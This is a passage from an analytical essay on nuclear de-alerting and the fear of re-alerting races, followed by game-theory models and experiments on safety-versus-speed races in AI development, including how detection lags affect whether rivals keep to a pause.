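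The fear of such a race could gradually shorten the delay even in peacetime. Bailey and Barish expect each side to practise returning its weapons to alert faster, perhaps neglecting safety. They also describe the opposite danger, that a cautious government might put off re-alerting for fear of provoking its rival, leaving its forces exposed.

Karas adds that a false alarm is most likely to cause a war during a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack. By then both sides might have put their weapons back on alert, removing the delay just when they needed it.

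### An example with ten missiles a side

Kristensen and McKinzie test the argument on two imaginary countries, red and blue. Each has ten missiles in silos, with ten warheads per missile, all off alert. In a crisis both rush to put their missiles back on alert, and blue finishes first.

Blue fires two missiles, which carry 20 warheads, and aims two warheads at each of red's ten silos. Each red missile has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, and blue still has 80 warheads. The chance that blue destroys all ten missiles is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. This leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one survives, and the ten warheads on a single missile could destroy ten blue cities.

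Kristensen and McKinzie consider that an unacceptable risk for blue. It surely is if the alternative is peace, but in a crisis the alternative may be that red finishes its preparations and strikes first. If blue's leaders think this is more than 40 percent likely, and consider the two outcomes equally bad, attacking looks less risky than waiting. So the example shows that even a very accurate first strike is a gamble, but it doesn't refute the fear of a race.

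The danger in this example depends heavily on each missile carrying multiple warheads, which lets blue use 20 warheads to destroy about 95. If each missile carried only one, blue would have ten warheads. Aiming two at each of five red silos would use up all of blue's missiles and leave red with at least five.

The example also puts every weapon in a silo the enemy can find. If red had one armed submarine hidden at sea, retaliation would be nearly certain however fast blue worked. Blue also has to finish well before red, because red could launch any missiles it had ready before blue's warheads landed.

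### Making a head start worthless

The real forces of 2012 were less dangerous than the example in some ways. Nearly all American land-based missiles carried one warhead, so Russia would have had to use about two warheads to destroy one. Kristensen and McKinzie calculate that an attack on all the American forces would have taken 943 warheads, more than Russia had on alert. The United States would have needed 516 for the equivalent attack on Russia, and it had 921 on alert. Russia therefore had more reason than the United States to fear falling behind in a race back to alert.

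They also calculated what a surprise attack would have achieved if every weapon had been off alert. About 88 warheads in American silos, or 37 in Russian ones, would probably have survived. If Russia had fired those 37 at American cities, they could have caused more than 115 million casualties.

That should deter almost anyone, but the calculation assumes the warheads are still on their missiles. If a country had moved them into storage, the attacker could destroy the storage sites, and the surviving missiles would have no warheads. Bailey and Barish also point out that a second strike could destroy the surviving missiles before crews got them ready.

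Armed submarines at sea avoid both problems, since they can take hours or days to prepare. Relying on them is the best answer to the fear of a race, but it suited the United States better than Russia. The United States had eight to ten missile submarines at sea at a time, while Russia had perhaps two on alert. Karas had noted the same imbalance in the 1990s, when Russia kept most of its submarines in port and most of its mobile missiles in garrison. Slower launches would have left those weapons more exposed.

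Kristensen and McKinzie call the re-alerting race a "straw man", partly because war plans already include something like it. In a serious crisis, the United States would arm its bombers and send more submarines to sea, and Russia would move mobile missiles into the forests. Each would see the other doing this, so staying on alert doesn't prevent a race. Kristensen and McKinzie would also rather have a race that takes three months than one that takes three hours, because leaders would have time to think and negotiate.

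They propose de-alerting in matched stages. In the first, the United States would take two-thirds of its land-based missiles off alert, and Russia would do the same with its SS-19s, an ageing type that carries several warheads. This would leave 660 American and 700 Russian warheads on alert. Neither side would gain much by rushing to restore the others, because the weapons still on alert could devastate either country. Both could also learn to carry out inspections before relying on them completely. Karas adds that any such scheme needs a plan for putting weapons back on alert as well as for taking them off.

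A state could instead renounce launch on warning and leave its weapons as they are. If it has a secure second strike, it doesn't have to race to match a rival's preparations. But the rival would have only a promise to rely on. Karas thinks the promise would be more reassuring if the state also gave up the weapons best suited to destroying silos.

Britain unilaterally lengthened the time it would need to launch its nuclear missiles. In 1998 the government said that its submarine on patrol would normally need several days' notice to fire, whereas Cold War crews had needed only minutes. An enemy that can't find the submarine gains nothing from the extra days. But the government refused to end continuous patrols, because it might then have to send a submarine to sea during a crisis.

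### Whether de-alerting gives leaders more time

The British government also refused to store the warheads ashore, partly because doing so "could force a government into earlier and hastier decision making". Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, similarly told Congress in 2012 that land-based missiles give a president the most time to consider the options because they launch so quickly.

If a missile takes five minutes to launch, a president can wait to decide until about five minutes before the last safe moment. If it takes a day, someone has to start preparing it a day ahead, when the president knows much less about what the enemy intends. De-alerting can therefore make a decision come earlier. But a mistaken decision to prepare is less dangerous than a mistaken decision to launch, because a president can call off preparations but can't recall a missile. At the same 2012 hearing, James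 Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, took the opposite view from Payne and said that fast-launch forces severely limit a president's time to deliberate.

Ford thinks the debate focuses too much on alert levels. He considers high alert worrying only when leaders have very little warning and believe they must launch before an attack lands. He would keep the weapons ready and reduce the pressure to use them, with missile defences and with command links that can survive an attack.

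Better command links would help whichever country built them without threatening any other. Missile defences are more doubtful, because they could reassure an American president while making a Russian one more anxious to launch early. Kristensen and McKinzie observe that Russian officials seem to worry more about American missile defences than about the hundreds of warheads on alert.

Winnefeld, the former NORAD commander, has proposed what he calls deciding under attack, a middle course between launching at once and doing nothing. The president would choose a response while the missiles were in flight, but commanders would carry it out only after explosions had confirmed the attack. In a false alarm, nothing would explode, so the order would not be carried out. If a real attack killed the president, the order would already exist.

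This delay needs no inspectors and involves no physical change that countries could race to reverse. But the country could lose most of its silo missiles while it waited, so the plan works only if its submarines and the communication links to them survive. The president would still have to decide within minutes, though a mistaken decision would do far less harm.

### The stand-downs of 1991 and the promises of 1994

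On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush ordered all strategic bombers off alert and short-range nuclear weapons off American ships. He also stood down 450 Minuteman II missiles that were due for destruction under an arms treaty. Eight days later, the Soviet Union announced matching steps on naval weapons, and it also announced matching steps on bombers. Bush had chosen not to negotiate first, saying that talks on short-range weapons "would only perpetuate these systems".

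Two years earlier General Colin Powell, the head of the US armed forces, had warned that reloading naval weapons in a crisis could send "an unintended and possibly exaggerated signal". In 1991 he carried out the order to unload them. NATO later lengthened the time its nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe would need to get ready, from minutes to weeks in 1995 and to months in 2002.

Kristensen and McKinzie stress that none of these steps proved destabilizing. But a race back to alert would start only in a grave crisis, and the two countries had none as serious as the Cuban missile crisis in the following twenty years. Ford also considers 1991 a weak precedent, because most of the weapons involved were ones neither side still needed, and both sides kept a large force on alert. Bailey and Barish say the Pentagon took the bombers off alert partly to save money.

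Still, American bombers have stayed off daily alert since 1991, though no treaty requires it. The delay has probably lasted because other weapons could be launched quickly if needed. By the break-even rule, it put the United States at almost no disadvantage against Russia.

In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to aim their missiles at the open ocean instead of at each other's countries. This gives some protection against an accidental launch, since the missile would fall into the sea, but none against a launch ordered by mistake, because crews can reload the real targets within minutes. Neither side can check which targets the other has loaded. US Strategic Command accepted the idea because it had "no deterrent or war fighting impact".

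The two governments also agreed in 2000 to build a joint centre in Moscow where Americans and Russians would share data on missile launches. It might have cleared up an alarm like the one over the Norwegian rocket without slowing either side's weapons, but it never opened. In 2009 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended reviving the plan.

### Locks on the weapons

Armed forces already accept some safeguards that slow a nuclear launch. According to Bailey and Barish, American crews must decode an authentic order before they can open the safe that holds the launch instructions. Opening it takes two people, each with part of the combination or key, and in Russia it takes three. The weapons also have their own codes or mechanical locks. With trained crews, these steps add very little time.

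Bailey and Barish, who praise these controls, object to keeping submarines' launch codes ashore. The radio signals that reach a submerged submarine carry data very slowly, and an attack might destroy the transmitters. The submarine would then have to come closer to the surface to get its codes, or might never receive them. A lock is much easier to accept if it prevents unauthorized launches without making authorized ones depend on something the enemy could destroy.

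According to a well-known story, the US Air Force once defeated such a lock. Blair wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, so that nothing would slow a launch, and had left them that way until 1977. He said that his checklist as a launch officer told crews to check that the dials showed only zeros. If he was right, civilian leaders believed in a safeguard that their commanders had made useless. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code. The matter remains unsettled, because Blair's account rests largely on his memory of the job and the Air Force has an obvious interest in denying it.

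### Why American reviews went no further

In April 1999 a Pentagon official, Ted Warner, told Congress that the department had studied several ways to take missiles off alert. He said that many were impossible to verify, and that the verifiable ones, such as removing warheads, might set off "a dangerous chain of events" if a country reversed them in a crisis.

Barack Obama promised during his 2008 campaign to work with Russia to take nuclear weapons off "hair-trigger alert". His administration's 2010 review kept the alert levels as they were, on the grounds that an adversary might attack before re-alerting was complete. Yet the same review kept spare warheads to load onto missiles and bombers in a crisis, and loading them would also look to Russia like preparation for war.

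Kristensen and McKinzie found that almost none of the studies they read analysed how a re-alerting race would unfold, and that the few that did were secret. They fault Bailey and Barish's Livermore paper for apparently assuming that the United States would de-alert alone. This criticism is not quite fair, because Bailey and Barish also consider a rival that agrees to de-alert and then cheats or returns its weapons to alert faster.

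Two former heads of Strategic Command, Cartwright and Eugene Habiger, endorsed de-alerting after they retired. Their support is evidence against the claim that de-alerting is technically unworkable. Habiger has described it as a political decision.

The Pentagon's 2026 review of nuclear strategy seems to have priorities other than taking weapons off alert. Mediafax's *NBC News*, a Romanian summary of the American broadcaster's reporting, describes a plan to give short-range nuclear weapons a larger role in a regional war with Russia or China. The title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) has a similar emphasis. Elbridge Colby, who leads the review, said it was "not designed to be a public-facing review", according to nuclear-news' *Pentagon’s secret plan* (2026), which reprints a critical opinion article. Outsiders may therefore never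 learn whether the review considered alert levels.

Verification has also become harder. The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's missile bases in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty that provided for the inspections.

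## Models in which rivals choose between speed and safety

Kristensen and McKinzie modeled two imaginary countries with ten missiles each to test the fear that rivals would race to put their missiles back on alert. Researchers have built similar models of races to develop a dangerous technology, usually advanced AI. In these models, caution delays the technology's development. In most of them, each side chooses one level of caution and keeps to it. When rivals can monitor each other and adjust as they go, separate questions arise about how quickly they can detect cheating.

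### Skill, caution and the number of teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

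A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e*, called enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. All choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But a team that would have won anyway is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n* on average. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

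*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

Adding teams therefore reduces safety, because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter. Teams take more precautions when μ is higher, because cutting corners gains them little when skill decides the race. Lower enmity also improves safety, and rivals could reduce enmity by merging their projects or sharing the proceeds. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies a pledge by developers to donate much of any extremely large profits, and finds that firms join more often when the competition is more dangerous, although rivals still have to believe the pledge.

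### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own skill, and when each team knows every team's skill. The table gives the chance of a disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any skill level | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
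| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Teams that know they are weak cut safety to stay competitive. If everyone's skill is public, the leader takes only as much care as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is only 0.3.

Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of a disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

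The harm from public information depends on the model. Emery-Xu's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* finds that public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead is highly decisive. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close may cut safety drastically. So inspections that reveal each side's progress could calm a race or intensify it.

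### Why two rivals may be worse than ten

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about numbers. His first example is the Manhattan Project, when some physicists feared that an atomic bomb might set off the atmosphere or the ocean. In his model, each developer decides how far to loosen the limits on its technology. Looser limits make the technology stronger in the contest for a prize, but the most reckless choice sets the risk of a catastrophe for everyone. Developers can hold back at a given level only if

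α × π × (*N* − 1) / (*N* × (*N* + π)) ≤ *E*.

Here *N* is the number of developers, and π is the prize's value to whoever wants it most, on a scale where the loss from a catastrophe is 1. α measures how strongly a technical edge decides the contest, and *E* is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when a developer loosens its limits by 1 percent. If π is 0.5 and α is 1, the left side is 0.10 with two developers and about 0.04 with ten, so a smaller danger is enough to restrain ten developers than to restrain two. Under this formula, two is the worst number of developers only if π is below 1, meaning that everyone values the prize less than avoiding the catastrophe.

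The two models reach different conclusions because they differ on who can cause the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI matters, so a team's carelessness can do harm only if that team wins, which becomes less likely as more teams join. Polborn assumes that a careless loser is just as dangerous. The expected harm from a developer's carelessness then stays high however many rivals it has, while its extra strength makes less difference when there are many. Several companies already run powerful AI systems at the same time, which fits Polborn's assumption better, unless the first to pass some threshold ends the competition.

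His model also has an equilibrium in which everyone drops all limits, whatever the parameter values. If α is large enough, that is the only equilibrium, even when the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) published a model in which more firms do make the race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms race to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks (AGI). Each firm divides a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

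When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects to be worse off if it achieves AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 1,000, and otherwise earns its maker 100. Achieving AGI first is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120 to a firm, but if a rival does so first, the firm can expect −200. If ten firms are equally likely to win and someone is certain to succeed, staying in the race is worth −192 on average and leaving is worth −200, so each firm stays. A firm with no rivals would stop, because stopping would be worth 0 and continuing −120.

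This may explain why some executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, since common limits relieve the pressure to keep pace. The hockey players who voted for compulsory helmets were in a similar position.

The model also suggests that going slower alone can be worthwhile, because rivals should slow down too if a firm credibly commits to a slower and safer approach. Based on the algebra from Armstrong and colleagues, the reason may be that a firm's precautions matter only if it wins. When a rival slows down, the firm is more likely to win, so its precautions are worth more to it. A promise that the firm could quietly drop would not have this effect. AI companies have since paused some of their work, and their rivals' responses are better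 evidence than the model of whether rivals slow down too.

Limiting firms' computing power doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of catastrophe. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety.

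### Short races and long ones

In the models so far, players cannot respond to a rival's carelessness. A 2020 model by The Anh Han and colleagues lets them choose between speed and safety again in every round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses that model's payoff rule with a benefit of 4 per round, which the players divide in proportion to their speed. Unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and 1 is subtracted from each safe player's share. Two safe players get 1 each, and two unsafe players get 2 each. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6.

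To see why the length of the race matters, suppose the first to finish also wins 100 and an unsafe player has a 55 percent chance of losing everything. A copier starts by playing safe and then repeats its rival's last move. The table shows a player's average payoff per round.

| Player and rival | Race of 6 steps | Race of 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe player or a copier | 9.3 | 1.08 |
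| Unsafe, against a player who is always safe | 12.3 | 1.19 |
| Unsafe, against a copier | 12.2 | 1.01 |

In the short race, a one-round head start lets the unsafe player win the prize before the copier can do much about it. In the long race, the prize is small compared with the number of rounds, and the copier soon stops the unsafe player from earning 2.4 a round. Unsafe play is then an advantage against a player who is always safe but not against a copier.

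However, reciprocity makes this difference only within a narrow range of risk, from about 52 to 59 percent in the 600-step race. Below that range, unsafe play has an advantage even against a copier, and above it, unsafe play has no advantage even against a player who is always safe.

### The payoff that turns a dilemma into an assurance game

Abraham and colleagues at RAND see the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman see it as a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the prisoner's dilemma with scores of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. Lowering only the score for racing alone to below 3 turns this into an assurance game, in which a side that expects its rival to hold back does better to hold back too. A penalty for cheating could lower that score, as could a belief that the lone racer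 would probably cause a catastrophe.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad the catastrophe has to be. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each can either race or pause to make the system completely safe. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system. A safe win is worth 1, and a loss of control lowers each state's payoff by *C*. The table uses their formulas for two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race where a small lead usually decides the outcome.

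| One state's expected payoff | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Pausing is always better |

The game changes from a dilemma to an assurance game when *C* reaches about 1.6, and a state should pause even alone when *C* exceeds about 8.9. A coordinated pause can therefore hold if the harm from losing control is somewhat larger than the benefit of a safe victory, but a unilateral pause is justified only if the harm is several times larger. If losing safely still brings 30 percent of the benefit of winning, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

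These thresholds apply only to equal rivals. If one state has a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale and *C* is 3, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard should race in the hope of overtaking it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, citing expert letters, opinion polls and new state safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is the greater risk suggests that some officials still put *C* low. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lets readers use sliders to enter their own estimates, including the probability of doom.

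The model's assumptions also favor pausing. If both states pause, each still has an even chance of winning with a perfectly safe system, whereas a real moratorium might keep the prize from both for decades. Some advocates of racing also doubt that waiting makes AI much safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that these advocates think safety researchers need the most advanced systems, both to study and to help with their work. If the advocates are right, a pause would delay safety research as well as dangerous AI.

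### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and had each play a company in a race. The experiment used the round payoffs described above, from 0.6 to 2.4. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending. When it ended, the player in front won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they were level.

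A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. In a race of average length, two players who always played safe would each get 59 units. Two who always played unsafe would each expect about 61 units in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group.

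The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. They registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a player's general willingness to gamble did not predict unsafe choices. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, and its players chose unsafe development more often. So people responded to risk to some extent, but many kept taking it when it was likely to lose them the prize.

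Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to follow a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. In one analysis, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of unsafe play by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. But when they accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

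The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, but this result was barely significant and depended on including first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

The experiment shows that people will take large private risks in a race even for a modest prize. It can't show that competition caused the risk-taking, because nobody played without a rival. Unsafe players also endangered only their own winnings, so the game leaves out the risk of a shared accident, which could turn an AI race into an assurance game.

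### Language models in the same race

Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues had seven language models play the race in groups of two to five. Before interpreting the moves, they tested whether the models understood the game. Models could recite the rules well and still lose track of who was ahead or miscalculate the expected payoff. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or relabeling the answers without changing the game, could alter their later moves.

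The models had no common strategy, and adding players did not consistently make them more or less safe. These results therefore can't settle the dispute about how the number of rivals affects safety, and they are a poor substitute for experiments with people.

Human experiments could test the models' predictions more directly. To test whether a credible promise slows rivals, researchers could let one player publicly commit to several safe rounds and see whether the other plays safe more often. They could also make one player's accident wipe out both players' winnings, then compare pairs who can make a binding agreement with pairs who can't.

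## How quickly cheating is detected and whether restraint holds

Rivals who can't make a binding agreement may still hold back if each expects cheating to start a race. A side tempted to cheat has to compare what it would gain before its rival reacts with what it would lose in the race that follows. How long it keeps the gain depends on the *detection lag*, the time between when it abandons restraint and when its rival finds out.

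Suppose that each of two developers earns *C* a year if both hold back and *R* a year if both race. A developer that races alone earns *T*, where *T* is more than *C* and *C* is more than *R*. Each holds back until it sees the other race, and then races for good, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. A cheater whose rival finds out after *L* years earns *T* until then and *R* afterwards. As in the exchanges' adoption game, let ρ be the share of the value of all future income that falls before the rival reacts. At an interest rate of *r*, ρ = 1 − e^(−*rL*). Restraint holds if

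ρ × *T* + (1 − ρ) × *R* ≤ *C*, which is the same as ρ ≤ (*C* − *R*) / (*T* − *R*).

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing alone gave a payoff of 30, mutual delay 20 and mutual racing 0, so ρ can be at most two-thirds. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, restraint holds if the detection lag is no more than 11 years. But a side can't punish its rival once the contest is over. If the contest lasts only a year on average, later payoffs count for much less, and restraint holds only if the lag is no more than one year.

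*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) proves that cooperation remains possible when news of cheating arrives after random lags. Results of this kind apply only if players are patient enough (a low *r* in the formula), and developers who expect the race to end soon may not be.

### Reaction time in the laboratory

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested how reaction time affected students playing a prisoner's dilemma. The students played in pairs for 60 seconds and then changed partners. When both players cooperated, each earned points at a rate of 10, and a player who cooperated while the other defected earned nothing. Some pairs could change their moves at any instant. Others played eight rounds of 7.5 seconds and saw each other's move only when a round ended.

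| Points for defecting alone / if both defect | (*C* − *R*) / (*T* − *R*) | Median cooperation, instant reaction | Median cooperation, eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 4 | 0.60 | 93% | 75% |
| 18 / 4 | 0.43 | 89% | 50% |
| 14 / 8 | 0.33 | 91% | 0% |
| 18 / 8 | 0.20 | 81% | 0% |

When players made a single choice for the whole minute, they almost never cooperated. In further sessions, Friedman and Oprea divided the minute into 2 to 60 rounds, and cooperation fell almost linearly as the rounds got longer. With two or four rounds, players never began to cooperate.

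Standard theory predicts that nobody will cooperate in any of these games, because everyone knows when the minute ends. Each player wants to defect just before the other does, so both keep moving their planned defection earlier until it reaches the start. Friedman and Oprea argue that players cooperate because they risk little by doing so. In the 18 / 4 game, a player who cooperates until the other defects loses at most 0.12 points out of 10 if reacting takes 0.6 seconds, but 1.5 points if it takes a whole round.

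The experiment isolates reaction time well because the payoffs and the length of play stayed the same. But the stakes were small, and no student could win outright by defecting once.

Fast reactions also help competitors cooperate at others' expense. Friedman and Oprea cite a computer system that let US airlines quickly see and match one another's prices in the 1990s. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped them keep prices high and cost consumers up to $2 billion.

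### Two firms and a moving safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety line, which stands for alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1.

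A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only while the more capable firm is above the line. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the line. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows with its own progress at a rate α and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller rate β.

Two firms that are both at the safety line can race or *pace*, which means advancing together at speed *g* so that neither crosses it. If one firm is ahead, pacing means that the leader waits for the other to catch up, unless safety is so far behind that the leader prefers to keep racing.

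If the hazard above the line is a constant λ, two cutoffs determine which behaviour can last. One is (1 − *g*)(α − β), the amount by which profits grow faster when both firms race than when both pace. When λ is below this cutoff, both firms earn more by racing, so permanent pacing fails and the game is a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

The higher cutoff for the hazard λ is (1 − *g*)α. Suppose a firm is ahead at the safety line and expects its rival to race whatever happens. By slowing to speed *g*, the firm gives up (1 − *g*)α of profit growth and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. If λ is above the cutoff, the firm does better by slowing down alone for a while, so racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium.

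With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between these cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in an assurance game. In Fudenberg and Koh's example from this region, with a hazard that rises above the line, a firm slightly ahead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, but that is enough to deter it from slowing down.

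All this assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Instant detection removes the prisoner's dilemma, so below the higher cutoff, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer it to racing.

### The longest lag that pacing can survive

Developers usually have models that outsiders haven't seen. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a firm's progress stays hidden for a time *L*, until the firm deploys it, and brings no profit or danger before then. A cheater can therefore race undetected for a time *L* and build a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L*. Its rival then starts racing too, but never closes the gap.

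Take a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.8. For each unit of starting profit, pacing forever is worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.4. Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the value of cheating becomes

(1 − e^(−2.3*L*)) / 2.3 + e^(−2.3*L*) / 2.8.

The first part covers the time before the rival finds out, and the second covers the race that follows, including the cheater's permanent lead. Cheating is worth less than pacing with no lag (0.357) but more with a very long one (0.435). Cheating and pacing are worth the same when e^(−2.3*L*) = 0.448, so pacing can last only if *L* is at most 0.349. Fudenberg and Koh don't work out this case, and all the figures in the table are new calculations from their formula.

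| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | pacing fails even with no lag |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | any lag |

The table is more useful for its pattern than for its specific lags. Small changes in the hazard greatly change the amount of secrecy that pacing can survive. A lag of 0.35 would be about four months if the time unit were a year, but that is not an estimate for real companies. With that unit, a hazard of 0.8 would mean a 55 percent chance of disaster in the first year above the line, and firms would value a dollar of profit a year away at 5 cents.

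Pacing can last at a hazard of 1.2, but it isn't guaranteed to. Whatever the lag, mutual racing is also an equilibrium under the looser definition that Fudenberg and Koh use for this part. If two firms are level and one keeps racing, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag before cheating is detected by reporting on models before deployment. They name METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In their model, a firm can gain by committing to such openness because its rival then has less reason to cheat.

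### Waiting for proof that a rival has stopped

More openness doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that start out racing to develop a technology. Once a firm stops, it can't restart. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. They keep earning from what they have already built. When one firm stops, the other finds out after a random delay.

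In the main numerical example, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 from its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 0.25 from its rival's. The hazard rate is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. Stopping together is worth 10 times current profit, while racing forever is worth 1.18 times. If each firm knows the other is rational, they can get stuck in an endless race only if the news takes more than 15 time units to arrive on average.

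Doubt about the rival makes stopping much harder. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, and that otherwise the other will race no matter what it sees. The firms could agree to stop on the same day, but each would be tempted to keep racing until it had proof that the other had stopped. Or one firm could stop first and hope that the other follows. The table, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, gives the value of each plan in multiples of current profit.

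| Average delay of news | Stop on the agreed day | Agree, then wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.33 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

When news is slow, a firm loses a lot by waiting for proof, so an agreement to stop together can hold. When the average delay in news falls to 1, waiting becomes the better choice and the agreement breaks down. News is still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile, so every equilibrium is an endless race. At a delay of 0.33, a firm would rather stop first than race forever, but the model's upper limit on the chance that two rational firms never stop is still about 66 percent.

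The harm arises because stopping is permanent, so a firm that waits for proof has nothing to fear from a rival that has stopped and can't start again. Most real pauses are reversible, so a firm that paused could resume if its rival took too long to follow. Fudenberg and Koh note that reversible stops would allow such threats, which could support an earlier stop or prolong the race. Their warning applies best to steps that are hard to undo, such as dismantling equipment.

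### Unequal rivals and a shrinking window

Both models assume two identical firms. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first the follower gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months.

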